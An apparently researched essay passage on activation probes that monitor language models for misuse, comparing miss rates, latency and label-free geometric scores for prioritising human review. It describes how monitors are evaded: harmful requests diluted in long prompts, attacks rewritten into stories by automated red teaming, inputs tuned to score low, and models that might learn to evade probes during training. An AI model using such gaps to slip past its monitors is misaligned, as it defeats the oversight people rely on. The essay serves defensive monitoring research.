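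| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks from automated red teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on long, ordinary coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request has little effect on the score of a long prompt. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten-token window, which largely solves that problem even though it was trained only on short prompts. Neither probe works well against automated red teaming, in which an AI model rewrote each attack to hide it in a story. A geometric monitor that averages activations over a whole prompt would probably have the same problem with long prompts.

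*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares Google's system with Anthropic's. Google's probes read one middle layer and only the user's input. Anthropic's read all layers and assess the input together with the model's answer to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also notes that both systems target misuse, so neither deals with models that learn to evade probes during reinforcement learning. Neither system is meant to catch plain errors or misgeneralization, so their success is little evidence of whether any monitor can catch a wrong birthday.

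The cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues presented in November 2026 depends even more heavily on labels. They trained it on more than a million passages, which a language model labelled by working through a long series of questions about each one. Detection was still improving when they had used all the data. A method without labels has to compete with probes that improve as companies collect more labels.

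Running a monitor live is becoming easier. Khatri's tool, also from November 2026, can run a probe before each new token and stop the response, or run it in the background and only record the result. Its introductory example uses a geometric score that needs no labels, stopping the response if the length of an activation vector exceeds a set limit. A neighbourhood statistic could be used in place of that score.

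Speed could still be a problem if the neighbour search takes longer than the model needs to produce a token. Khatri tested a deliberately slow background probe that took about twice as long as the model needed per token. It either skipped about half of the activations or, when set to process them all, cut the model's output rate by 53%. Eight small neural-network probes added only about 2.7% to the time per token. These tests used a small model on a laptop processor, so they don't show how much probes would slow a model on the hardware that companies use. Searching once per prompt instead of once per token would avoid most of the delay.

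The developers of these systems do not present them as sufficient protection. Khatri writes that a probe "should never be the sole safety control". Kramár and colleagues consider cyber misuse detection far from robust to adversarial attacks. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Lindsey cited an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

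### What is left for geometry without labels

A distance score could flag inputs that lie far from a labelled probe's training data. For these inputs, a low probe score is weak evidence that the input is harmless, so the system could send them to a larger model. This might have helped with the long prompts that the linear probe missed, but so might a simple rule that sends every long prompt to the larger model. A distance score needs to outperform such rules before it is worth adding.

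Geometry may be more useful for choosing which cases people should review and label. Suppose a million requests include 100 examples of a new kind of failure, and reviewers have time for 500 requests. A random sample of 500 would contain 0.05 examples on average, so the reviewers would almost certainly find none. If a geometric score has an AUROC of 0.746, as in Yin and colleagues' better-known result for wrong answers, and the scores for failures and other requests follow bell curves of equal width, the 500 highest-scoring requests would contain about one. A score with that hit rate is useless for blocking failures as they happen, but it yields nearly 20 times as many examples as random sampling, and one example may be enough for reviewers to recognise the problem and search for more. Their labels could then be used to train a probe.

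This use also avoids some of the problems with thresholds. The number of reviews determines the cut-off, and reviewers can examine the most unusual requests in each domain separately, so a change of topic does not fill the list with one kind of text. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and does not interrupt a user.

The list can still fail, because someone can keep requests off it by tuning them to score low. Reviewers should therefore choose part of their sample at random, regardless of score.
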